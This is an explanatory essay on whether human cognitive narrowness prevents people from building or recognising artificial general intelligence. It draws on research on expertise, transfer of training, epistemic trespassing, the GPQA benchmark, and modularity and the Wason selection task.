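# Human narrowness and the feasibility of artificial general intelligence

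## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Most definitions compare that range with what people can do, but they differ on how much of it a system must cover and how well. General intelligence is competence across many different kinds of task, or the ability to acquire it, and it comes in degrees. The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra.

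Some people doubt that humans could build an artificial general intelligence, because humans are themselves narrow. People judge well in the fields they have practised and poorly outside them. Few cardiologists, for example, could say whether a merger agreement protects the buyer. Human cognition as a whole may also suit only a small range of problems. Some conclude from this that human developers cannot build a general intelligence, others that they would not recognise one if they had it, and others that the term "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything.

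### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or planning a battle. The usage did not spread. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought was too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

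Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He liked that the term echoed the general factor, or *g*, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in people's scores on different tests. But the word "general" bothered him because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". So Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, never used it to mean a machine that succeeds at everything. He and others wanted a term that contrasted with programs such as Deep Blue, which only played chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the new name as an attempt to return the field to its original goal.

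### The argument in steps

Assembled from its several versions, the argument runs:

1. Human cognition is reliable only in limited domains.
2. Developers can aim only at what they can conceive, specify or check.
3. A general intelligence would have to be competent beyond the domains in which its developers are reliable.
4. Therefore developers cannot build a general intelligence, or they could not recognise one, or the phrase is empty.

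Many people, including believers in AGI, expect a general intelligence to go beyond what its developers planned for. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) says such a system should handle problems "quite different from those anticipated by its creators".

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) makes the fullest case for the claim about what developers can aim at. Roitblat starts from a standard division of machine learning into representation (how a system encodes a problem), evaluation (what counts as a better answer) and optimisation (the search for better answers). He argues that people supply the first two by choosing the training data, the layers of the network, the way words become numbers, the training task and the criteria of progress. The machine then adjusts its parameters. He compares giving the machine credit for the result to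 crediting someone with a marathon after they drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across. Roitblat calls the machine's dependence on these human choices "anthropogenic debt", and holds that a general intelligence would have to eliminate it by making its own representations and evaluations.

The marathon comparison works well for explaining who did the hard part of the work, but less well for explaining how many kinds of problem the finished system can handle. A system might owe everything to its designers and still handle a wider range of problems than any of them. Roitblat allows that general intelligence may be achievable through inventions nobody has yet made.

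The argument also has a logical gap. Even if people are reliable in only a few domains, and can aim only at what they can conceive, specify or check, this does not establish how far they can aim. To reach a conclusion, the argument needs the carry-over premise, which says that people's ability to specify and check tasks extends no further than their ability to do them. This premise is easy to grant without noticing, because "reliable" in the opening step can mean reliable at doing a task, at saying what the task is, or at judging the result. If the premise is granted, the argument has real force against building and recognising AGI.

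### One person's limits and the limits of the species

"Human cognition is reliable only in limited domains" can mean two things. Individual narrowness is the claim that a person's judgement is reliable only in fields they have practised. Species narrowness is the claim that human cognition as a whole suits a limited range of problems, so no training would make anyone competent at some tasks. Yampolskiy (2020) gives examples of both in *Human ≠ AGI*. Only a tiny fraction of people can do leading research in quantum physics, which is a difference between individuals. He thinks nobody could learn to tell a person's age or smoking status from a photograph of the retina, though software can already do this.

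People have long made up for individual narrowness by hiring others with different skills. A hospital, for example, does not need one doctor who has mastered every specialty. This does not work for species narrowness, because no human has the missing ability. Species narrowness is also somewhat hard to notice. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun to the effect that people think they are general because they cannot imagine the tasks beyond their comprehension.

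How much either kind of narrowness matters depends on how broad the target intelligence is. Gubrud's definition asks for a machine that can replace human brains at work. Some person already does each of the tasks in that range, so species narrowness puts none of them beyond human judgement, and the only difficulty is that no one person has mastered them all. The other extreme is universal intelligence, which means success across all computable environments. Humans fall hopelessly short of it, but so must every finite system, whoever builds it. Humans' lack of universal intelligence does not imply that they cannot build a machine of merely human breadth, though the two targets are easy to confuse.

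François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) avoids the slide. Chollet calls it conceptually unsound to pursue general intelligence "in an absolute sense", and says that people building systems with broad abilities must start by choosing a scope. He grants that they might match human intelligence across its own scope, and even go beyond it. Species narrowness matters most for that last goal, which involves problems that no human handles well.

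### Doing, specifying and checking

Doing a task means producing a good answer. Specifying it means stating what would count as a good answer, which requires much less than laying out the steps that lead to one. Checking it means telling whether a given answer is good. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can say exactly what they want and check the product with a calculator.

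Yampolskiy's retina example goes further because, on his account, no human can do the task. Yet anyone can state the task in a sentence, and a clerk with the patients' records can check the answers. One such case is enough to refute the carry-over premise as a universal rule. A defender would have to make the weaker claim that the premise holds for enough of the tasks a general intelligence would face.

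The weaker version has some merit. Roitblat points to ill-structured problems, which have no fixed set of moves and no easily verified goal. One example is whether Venice should install flood barriers, raise the city, or focus on cutting carbon emissions. People are unsure how to solve this problem, and for much the same reasons they are unsure what a solution would look like or how they would know that one had worked. Here the limits on solving a problem, specifying a solution and checking it do seem to occur together.

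The word "conceive" in the argument also needs care. Developers can aim at a problem they have never thought of by describing a class of problems that includes it. For example, the goal "Prove any true statement that someone writes in this formal language" covers infinitely many theorems that nobody has thought of.

Changes in how programmers work have made checking the most important of these abilities. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom O'Reilly quotes, says that older software automates what you can specify, meaning spell out as a procedure, while newer software automates what you can verify. A programmer who trains a network sets an objective instead of writing a procedure for the task, and training searches for something that meets it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes this into a rule of thumb that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional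 to how verifiable the task is. The rule is a generalisation from the history of the field, and nobody has derived it from anything deeper. But if it is even roughly right, developers are limited mainly by what they can check, and far less by their own skill at the task.

### A team with three fields to cover

Suppose a team of programmers wants one system that is good at medicine, contract law and number theory. No one on the team can judge the system's work in all three fields, and perhaps no one can judge it in any of them.

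Number theory is the easiest field for the team to check. The system can write its proofs in Lean, a program that checks a formal proof line by line, and *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists proofs, along with computer code, among the things that are hard to produce and comparatively easy to verify. A programmer who could not follow the proof can still learn that it is correct. The only job left for a person is to make sure that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. The team might need a number theorist for that, but reading a statement correctly is usually far easier than proving it.

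Medical questions generally have correct answers, but finding them can be slow and expensive. A biopsy may settle a diagnosis, but it may take five years to learn whether a treatment was wise, and even then a patient sometimes recovers in spite of the treatment. The team can buy records that include outcomes and pay physicians to grade answers. The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* warns against treating all hard-to-verify tasks as alike. Many medical tasks appear to be hard to verify only because checking them is expensive, and a commenter on the essay thinks such tasks will probably be automated much sooner than the others.

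Contract law is a harder case. Whether a clause is sound depends partly on how a court would treat it, but most contracts never reach a court, and experienced lawyers disagree about drafting. The team will probably hire several lawyers and train the system to produce what they approve of. The design target (what the developers are in fact trying to make the system do, as determined by their goals, data, rewards and tests) would then be contracts that these lawyers approve of, which may or may not be good contracts.

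The team needed a way to check work in each of the three fields, not a member who could judge all of them. It found a proof checker for number theory, outcomes and physicians for medicine, and expert opinion for law, so the narrowness of individual members did little damage. Some tasks will cross fields. If a hospital wants an agreement that divides liability for a trial drug's side effects, a lawyer can judge the wording and a physician can judge the risk, but each has to trust the other's half. Hospitals and law firms already work this way. The serious problem would be a contract so intricate, or a treatment so novel, that no specialist could assess it and no later event would show whether it worked.

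### Three conclusions that need different support

The claim that developers cannot build a general intelligence covers every possible method, including methods by which a system learns things its makers do not know. It therefore requires a strong form of the carry-over premise. Chess is evidence against that form, since people who could not beat the world champion wrote the program that did. A sceptic can fairly reply that chess is a single game with a clear winner. It is then an empirical question how many other tasks resemble chess in the relevant way.

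Developers might build a general intelligence even if they could not recognise it. To show that they could not recognise it, one needs a reason to think that no test available to humans could distinguish broad competence from a large stock of narrow tricks. Roitblat argues that a system might pass any given test by a method that works only for that test, so inferring general intelligence from success commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Success would indeed not prove general intelligence, but most scientific evidence has the same logical form and still makes some hypotheses more probable than others. The team in the example could wait until training was over, pick a fourth field at random, such as geology, and hire a geologist to set the questions. A good result would not be strict proof, but it would be hard to explain by tricks for the other three fields. Recognising AGI would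 be easier still for those who define it by what a system can do, whatever the mechanism.

The claim that "artificial general intelligence" is an empty phrase is about meaning and needs no premise about developers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of them in tension with one another. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, regard human generality as an illusion and "AGI" as a flawed name for the field's goal. The goal they propose instead is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans cannot, so their position does not imply that machines will stay narrow.

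This conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can build a general intelligence. If "general intelligence" refers to nothing, that claim is not a prediction about machines. Yampolskiy agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that humans are not general, but he reserves the term AGI for something much broader than human ability and expects machines to achieve it. Careful people have thus drawn opposite conclusions about AGI from the same premise about human narrowness, which suggests that the premise settles little by itself.

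### The opposing view

In its strongest form, the reply is that general intelligence is the capacity to learn a wide variety of things, and it has never had to mean mastering all of them. People have it to some degree, so physical systems can have it. To produce it in a machine, developers need a learner, enough experience for it to learn from, and some way of telling better results from worse. They do not need to be able to do what the learner ends up doing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made the first of these points in December 2025, when he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

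The weakest part of the reply is its reliance on "some way of telling better results from worse", which is easy to find in number theory but much harder to find in contract law. Some of the reply's supporters think events have already made the question moot. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, whose case Johnson reports, hold that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. They differ over whether AGI requires efficient learning or only broad competence, and neither side says that humans are unable to judge the machines' work.

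## How good is human judgement outside its own domain?

Individual narrowness is easier to test than species narrowness, because when one person's judgement fails, someone else can usually give the right answer. Psychologists have studied individual narrowness for more than a century, by changing the material experts work with to see how much of their skill remains, and by training people on one task to see whether they improve at others.

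### What chess masters remember

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) asked whether chess masters simply have better memories. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then had them reconstruct the positions on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On randomly shuffled boards, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

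Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks. Everyone's short-term memory holds only about five chunks, so a master's advantage depends on the board containing groups he has learned from years of play.

Three players make a very small sample, and later work corrected the result for random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest. The advantage was small, with an extra 400 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, corresponding to about one more piece recalled on a random board and about five more on a real one. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) extended the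 comparison to fields such as music and programming. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between skill and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished.

This correction gives little support to the idea that masters have better memories in general, because a few familiar chunks turn up by chance even on a shuffled board, and a master knows more of them. Gobet and Simon also cite a 1927 study in which top masters beat a control group only on tests that involved chess material.

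### Does practice at one task help with another?

Recalling a chessboard is quite different from judging a medical treatment or a contract. A more direct test of narrowness is whether getting better at one task makes people better at others. Teachers around 1900 hoped that careful schoolwork would train pupils' attention in general. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports an experiment in which five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s* until they had improved considerably. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of random capitals. The skill carried over only in part. Accuracy improved most clearly with *s* and *p* and with *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair.

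Another subject trained for about 250 minutes at marking English verbs. The time for a batch of pages fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the subject was barely faster after the training, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned against relying on any single record. They also found that eight people who took some of the tests twice, with no training in between, were 5 to 14% faster the second time. Without that comparison, they could easily have credited the training with a gain that came from repeating the test.

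Modern studies of "brain training" have the same problem, and people who know they are being trained also expect to improve. A good study therefore has an active control group, whose members spend the same time on another engaging activity. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 21,968 participants in studies of training with memory exercises, video games, music, chess or games that involve physical exercise. The raw average for far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised, was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. It fell to 0.00 when the analysis counted only studies with active controls and corrected for unpublished results. Near transfer, meaning improvement on closely related tasks, remained.

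There is some disagreement about whether the type of control group matters. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which it made no difference to the size of the effect, but also cites a thorough analysis that found practically no evidence of far transfer. The evidence on chess is more limited, with only three samples that had active controls.

These results support individual narrowness, but they concern only whether practising one task improves performance on others. Someone who wants to be good at contract law studies it directly. Even if far transfer were zero, people could still learn any number of fields one at a time. Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects improved readily at verbs, adjectives, prepositions and several pairs of letters once they practised each.

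General principles also seem to carry further than drilled habits. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Some of them first learned how light bends as it enters water, which makes the target appear to be somewhere it isn't. When the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target. This is fairly near transfer, since only the depth had changed, but the explanation the boys carried over would apply at any depth.

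Schooling appears to have broader effects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by roughly one to five points. This is compatible with the failure of brain training, because training programmes are usually short and drill one kind of activity, while school lasts for years and covers many subjects. The IQ gain does not make anyone a competent judge of an unfamiliar field, though it may make the field easier to learn.

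### When expert intuition deserves trust

Long practice in a field does not guarantee good judgement even inside it. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. The two psychologists worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on most points. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

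Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock traders do not meet the first condition. If public information could predict how a share will do, its price would already reflect that information.

Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-range predictions of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated people predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee. If so, the result supports individual narrowness less than it first appears to, because the experts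 had no advantage even inside their own field.

Skill can also be uneven within a single job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but poor at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to predict whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The "limited domains" in the first step of the argument against AGI are therefore often smaller than a profession.

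People are also bad at sensing where their skill ends. Their confidence depends largely on whether the available information fits together, and flimsy information can fit together very well. A wrong intuition feels no different from a right one. But weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein think this is because their work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

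### Experts who trespass

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines an epistemic trespasser as an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills it requires. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

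A trespasser might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that evidence from their own field already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. The philosopher Ballantyne thinks trespassers are rarely in a position to make any of these claims. Research on transfer counts against the claim that skills carry over, and a newcomer has no track record to show that theirs did. He compares such a person to a classical pianist who says he can play bebop without having studied jazz, a claim best tested by asking him to play.

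Other writers find this too strict. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, although outsiders must also know when to defer and to whom. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne considers the downsides of trespassing but never whether outsiders might do some good.

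Ballantyne's rule leaves room for AI developers. He objects to confident opinions about another field, but accepts that it can be fine to investigate its questions. A programmer can build a system to read X-rays without holding an opinion about any particular X-ray. The programmer would trespass if they announced that the system's readings were good without asking a radiologist or looking at what happened to the patients.

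### How far an outsider gets in half an hour

The best-known measurement of what a clever outsider can do comes from a test for AI models. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other people who had a doctorate in the same field, or were working towards one, tried to answer them. So did people with similar training in a different field, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the scores as 65% for the specialists and 34% for the outsiders. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. (Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, attaches the human scores to the hardest 198 questions, but Rein and colleagues reported them for a larger set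 of 546.)

Trained scientists working outside their field thus scored only nine percentage points above chance, even with half an hour and internet access. This is strong evidence of individual narrowness, but the gap between them and specialists is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because Rein and colleagues wanted questions that outsiders could not answer by searching. Even the specialists missed the official answer about a third of the time.

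Human scores on such a test depend a good deal on its conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that they can come out too low if people lack time, tools or incentives. GPQA's outsiders had a reasonable amount of time to answer a question but far too little to learn a field. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about experiments, paid each of its 24 participants to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, even though they all had research experience directly related to the tasks. Nobody knows what GPQA's outsiders would have scored after a year of study, but the specialists also had to learn their fields.

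GPQA also shows how little a developer's own score can matter. A programmer who would get 34% on the questions can still mark a model's answers correctly with the answer key, but only because specialists wrote the key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) explains that the company, which also tests models, no longer runs the questions on new releases because scores have reached the ceiling.

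### Recognising an answer one could not have found

Psychology has a counterpart to the carry-over premise, the idea that people can specify and check only the tasks they can do. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who know little about a subject to be unaware of how little they know. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, whom Ballantyne quotes, proposed that this happens because people need the same knowledge to recognise a correct judgement as to produce one. If this held for every task, developers could not tell good work from bad in any field they had not mastered.

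Kahneman and Klein describe cases where people can recognise a right answer that they could not easily find themselves. In one test of creativity, people look for a single word that goes with three others. Few can quickly find the word for "dive, light, rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. In chess, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, but those grandmasters could recognise that the idea was right when someone led them through it.

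In both cases the checker can connect the answer to something they already know, whether ordinary English or the rules and common patterns of chess. Kruger and Dunning's explanation fits better when people can check a judgement only by making it again themselves. Someone with no legal training reading a contract is in that position, and a lawyer's explanation of the clauses helps only if the lawyer is right.

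Even when people can check an answer, they often don't. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Simple addition shows that the total would then be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get this wrong, and at some less selective universities about 90% do. Developers have an advantage here because they can write a check into a program once and run it on every answer.

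### Counting the team, the library and the instruments

The discussion so far has been about people working alone or with a search engine, but teams build large AI systems. Ballantyne thinks that trespassers should usually either learn the second field or give confident answers only to questions that their own field can settle. When neuroscientists said they had shown free will to be an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to assess the claim. Few of his colleagues did the same, and no one can do it for every field. Since many important questions cannot be answered without trespassing, Ballantyne suggests working with people from the other field, who can test and criticise an outsider's answers.

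Organisations can also extract knowledge from specialists and pass it on. When the neonatal nurses could not explain how they spotted infections, researchers questioned them about particular babies and compiled the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course to teach the signs to new nurses.

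Simple statistical formulas can outperform specialists. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with such formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

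In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to imitate how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Fitting such a formula requires statistics and clinicians' answers, but no skill at diagnosis.

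Teams, libraries and instruments seem to make any one developer's narrowness manageable, but developers still have to choose whom to trust. Someone who knows no law has to pick good lawyers, for example. Ballantyne leaves open how an outsider could tell whether a collaborator represents the field well, or what to do when qualified experts disagree. Track records help in fields with clear feedback, because bad practitioners will have visible failures. They help much less in fields such as clinical psychology or personnel selection, where Kahneman and Klein report that experienced professionals often perform poorly.

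Questions that span several fields are harder still. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs requires evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so any specialist who offers a complete answer has to make judgements outside their own field. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions are like this. A group of specialists can work on such a question together, but each has to take much of what the others say on trust.

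Pooling specialists also cannot supply a skill that none of them has. If long-term political events are as unpredictable as Kahneman and Klein believe, hiring more political experts will do little to help a developer train a system to forecast them. Adding people does not remove errors that nearly everyone makes, either. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) trace some of these errors to how the human brain evolved.

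## Is human intelligence general, or does it only seem so to us?

If evolution shaped the errors that nearly everyone makes, it may also have limited which problems people can solve, or even think of. Evidence for these limits has to come from animals and machines that outperform people, or from experiments in which people handle one version of a problem well and another badly.

### The case that people are specialists

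Yann LeCun has argued for years that human intelligence is narrow. In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he imagined a surgeon cutting the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibres, and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed way. The brain still receives every signal, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive at distant places in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun said that even someone who had the operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people. Human vision depends on wiring that suits a world in which nearby points usually belong together.

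He then counted the tasks that a visual system might face. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a task consists of answering yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. Two fibres have four patterns, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible tasks. Three fibres have eight patterns and 256 tasks. In general, *n* fibres allow 2 to the power of 2ⁿ tasks. A million fibres allow so many tasks that the visual cortex can perform only a minute fraction of them. LeCun concluded that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

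The count is correct, but it applies to every physical system. Almost all of these tasks have no pattern for a learner to pick up, so the only way to specify one is to list the answer for every input. There are far fewer short descriptions than lists, so fewer than one list in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the list itself. For a million fibres, the list would be too long for any computer to store. The argument rules out universal intelligence for both people and machines, but it does not show that people are narrower than the machines they might build.

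In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there can never be a completely general intelligence, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats another when averaged over all possible problems. He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and he doesn't claim that humans are too narrow to build them.

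Goldfeder and colleagues rely more on comparisons with machines and animals. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because computers now play far better. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that people "suck" at chess because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves. Many animals also do things that people do badly or not at all, such as finding their way by echoes.

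These comparisons measure how well people perform more than the range of things they can learn. Chess is about 1,500 years old, so evolution cannot have prepared anyone for it, yet millions of people play it competently. This counts against the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that humans adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Echolocation is also a matter of degree. Some blind people locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though much less precisely than bats.

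A better objection is that humans choose the tasks used to judge whether their intelligence is general. People often say that human intelligence is general because it can specialise in anything, and cite medicine, mathematics, plumbing and chess, all of which are things humans do. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes François Chollet making the same point about intelligence tests, which contain only tasks that people can perform. Doing well on such tasks cannot show that human ability extends beyond them.

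Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are much harder for computers than tasks people find hard, such as chess. In a 1998 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computers to a slow flood that had reached the foothills and that he expected to cover the peaks within another half century.

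The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that walking evolved over a far longer period than arithmetic. If so, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes, and human abilities are uneven in ways that reflect the needs of survival. But in this case people mainly overlook their own skill. Walking across a room feels effortless, and only the attempt to build a walking robot showed how difficult it is. The paradox is therefore better evidence of hidden strengths than of hidden weaknesses.

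Yampolskiy's argument is closer to a proof. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He then points to things that narrow AI systems can already do but humans cannot learn to do. Besides the retinal photographs, his examples include working out a password from the sound of typing and using a light bulb as a microphone. He concludes that humans are not general.

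The conclusion follows mostly from the definition. Humans and dolphins would each fail the test if each could learn one thing that the other could not, and an agent could pass only if its abilities included everyone else's. Yampolskiy accepts this and equates AGI with superintelligence. He also specifies that the tasks are impossible for "computer-unaided humans", but people have written software that lets them recover a password from typing sounds. Developers work with computers, so we can't judge what they can do from the limits of an unaided brain alone.

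### Does the mind consist of special-purpose parts?

Evolution could have made humans narrow by giving them a collection of separate mental tools instead of one general ability. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of such tools, which he called modules, in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that he thought modules tend to have. A module handles one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, and cannot draw on most of what the person knows. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates this last limit, because its arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them.

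Fodor's modules give little support to the idea that our species' intelligence is narrow, because he confined them to systems such as perception and language. He thought that reasoning could draw on anything a person knows. For example, a juror can use what she knows about tides to doubt an alibi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later theorists Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that reasoning, planning and decision-making consist of modules too.

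The best-known evidence for special-purpose reasoning comes from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) examines situations in which one person provides a benefit on condition that the other gives something back. People in every documented culture do this, and chimpanzees may too, so the practice could be millions of years old. Because anyone who trades favours risks being cheated by people who take the benefit and give nothing, Cosmides and Tooby expected natural selection to have produced a mechanism for detecting cheats.

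Cosmides and Tooby chose to study reasoning because most people consider it the clearest case of an all-purpose ability. Social exchange is very simple compared with vision or language, so a powerful general intelligence should manage it without special machinery. They argue that if people have such machinery anyway, human general intelligence must be relatively weak.

The main test is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to find out whether this rule is true of the four: "If there is a D on one side, then there is a 3 on the other." The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter on its back. *Tversky and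 Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right. In the students' version of the puzzle, 46% chose the equivalent of D and 3, and 33% chose the equivalent of D alone.

People do much better when the rule concerns behaviour. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other. Most people know to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although these cards correspond exactly to D and 7.

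*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The correct pair of cards made up 19% of answers for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport, and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. These percentages count only the four most common combinations of cards, so the share of all participants who answered correctly would be lower. But the gap between 19% and 64% is hard to explain if people apply the same logic to every subject.

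Cosmides and Tooby attribute this result to a specialised ability to detect cheats. They report that this ability appears by the age of three or four, and that people who live by hunting and gardening in the Amazon detect cheats as reliably as adults in market economies. Cosmides also reversed the rule in experiments published in 1989, so that the cards that would expose a cheat were no longer the logically correct ones. Most people still chose the cards that would expose a cheat, which counts against the simpler idea that social subjects just help people think logically.

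Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 rival theories of the task and called the number embarrassing for cognitive science. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general rules about permission from ordinary life. This would cover the drinking rule, which is not obviously an exchange of favours. The beer version may also be easier because people accept the rule and look for who might be breaking it, whereas with letters and numbers they have to find out whether the rule is true.

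Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual wrong answer is often sensible outside the laboratory. Asking sick people what they ate, which is like turning over the 3, is a useful way to find out whether a certain mushroom makes people ill. Asking healthy people, which is like turning over the 7, would take a long time and usually reveal nothing, because there are many of them and few have eaten it.

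Ragni and colleagues found that a theory from 1970 fitted the results best. It holds that people first look for cases that match a rule, and that some then realise they should look for cases that would break it. Philip Johnson-Laird co-wrote both the theory and the review that favours it. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) gives the abstract of a longer analysis of the same 228 experiments. When participants repeated the task and received feedback, they switched from matching cases to possible counterexamples, so people's first answers are a poor measure of what they can learn.

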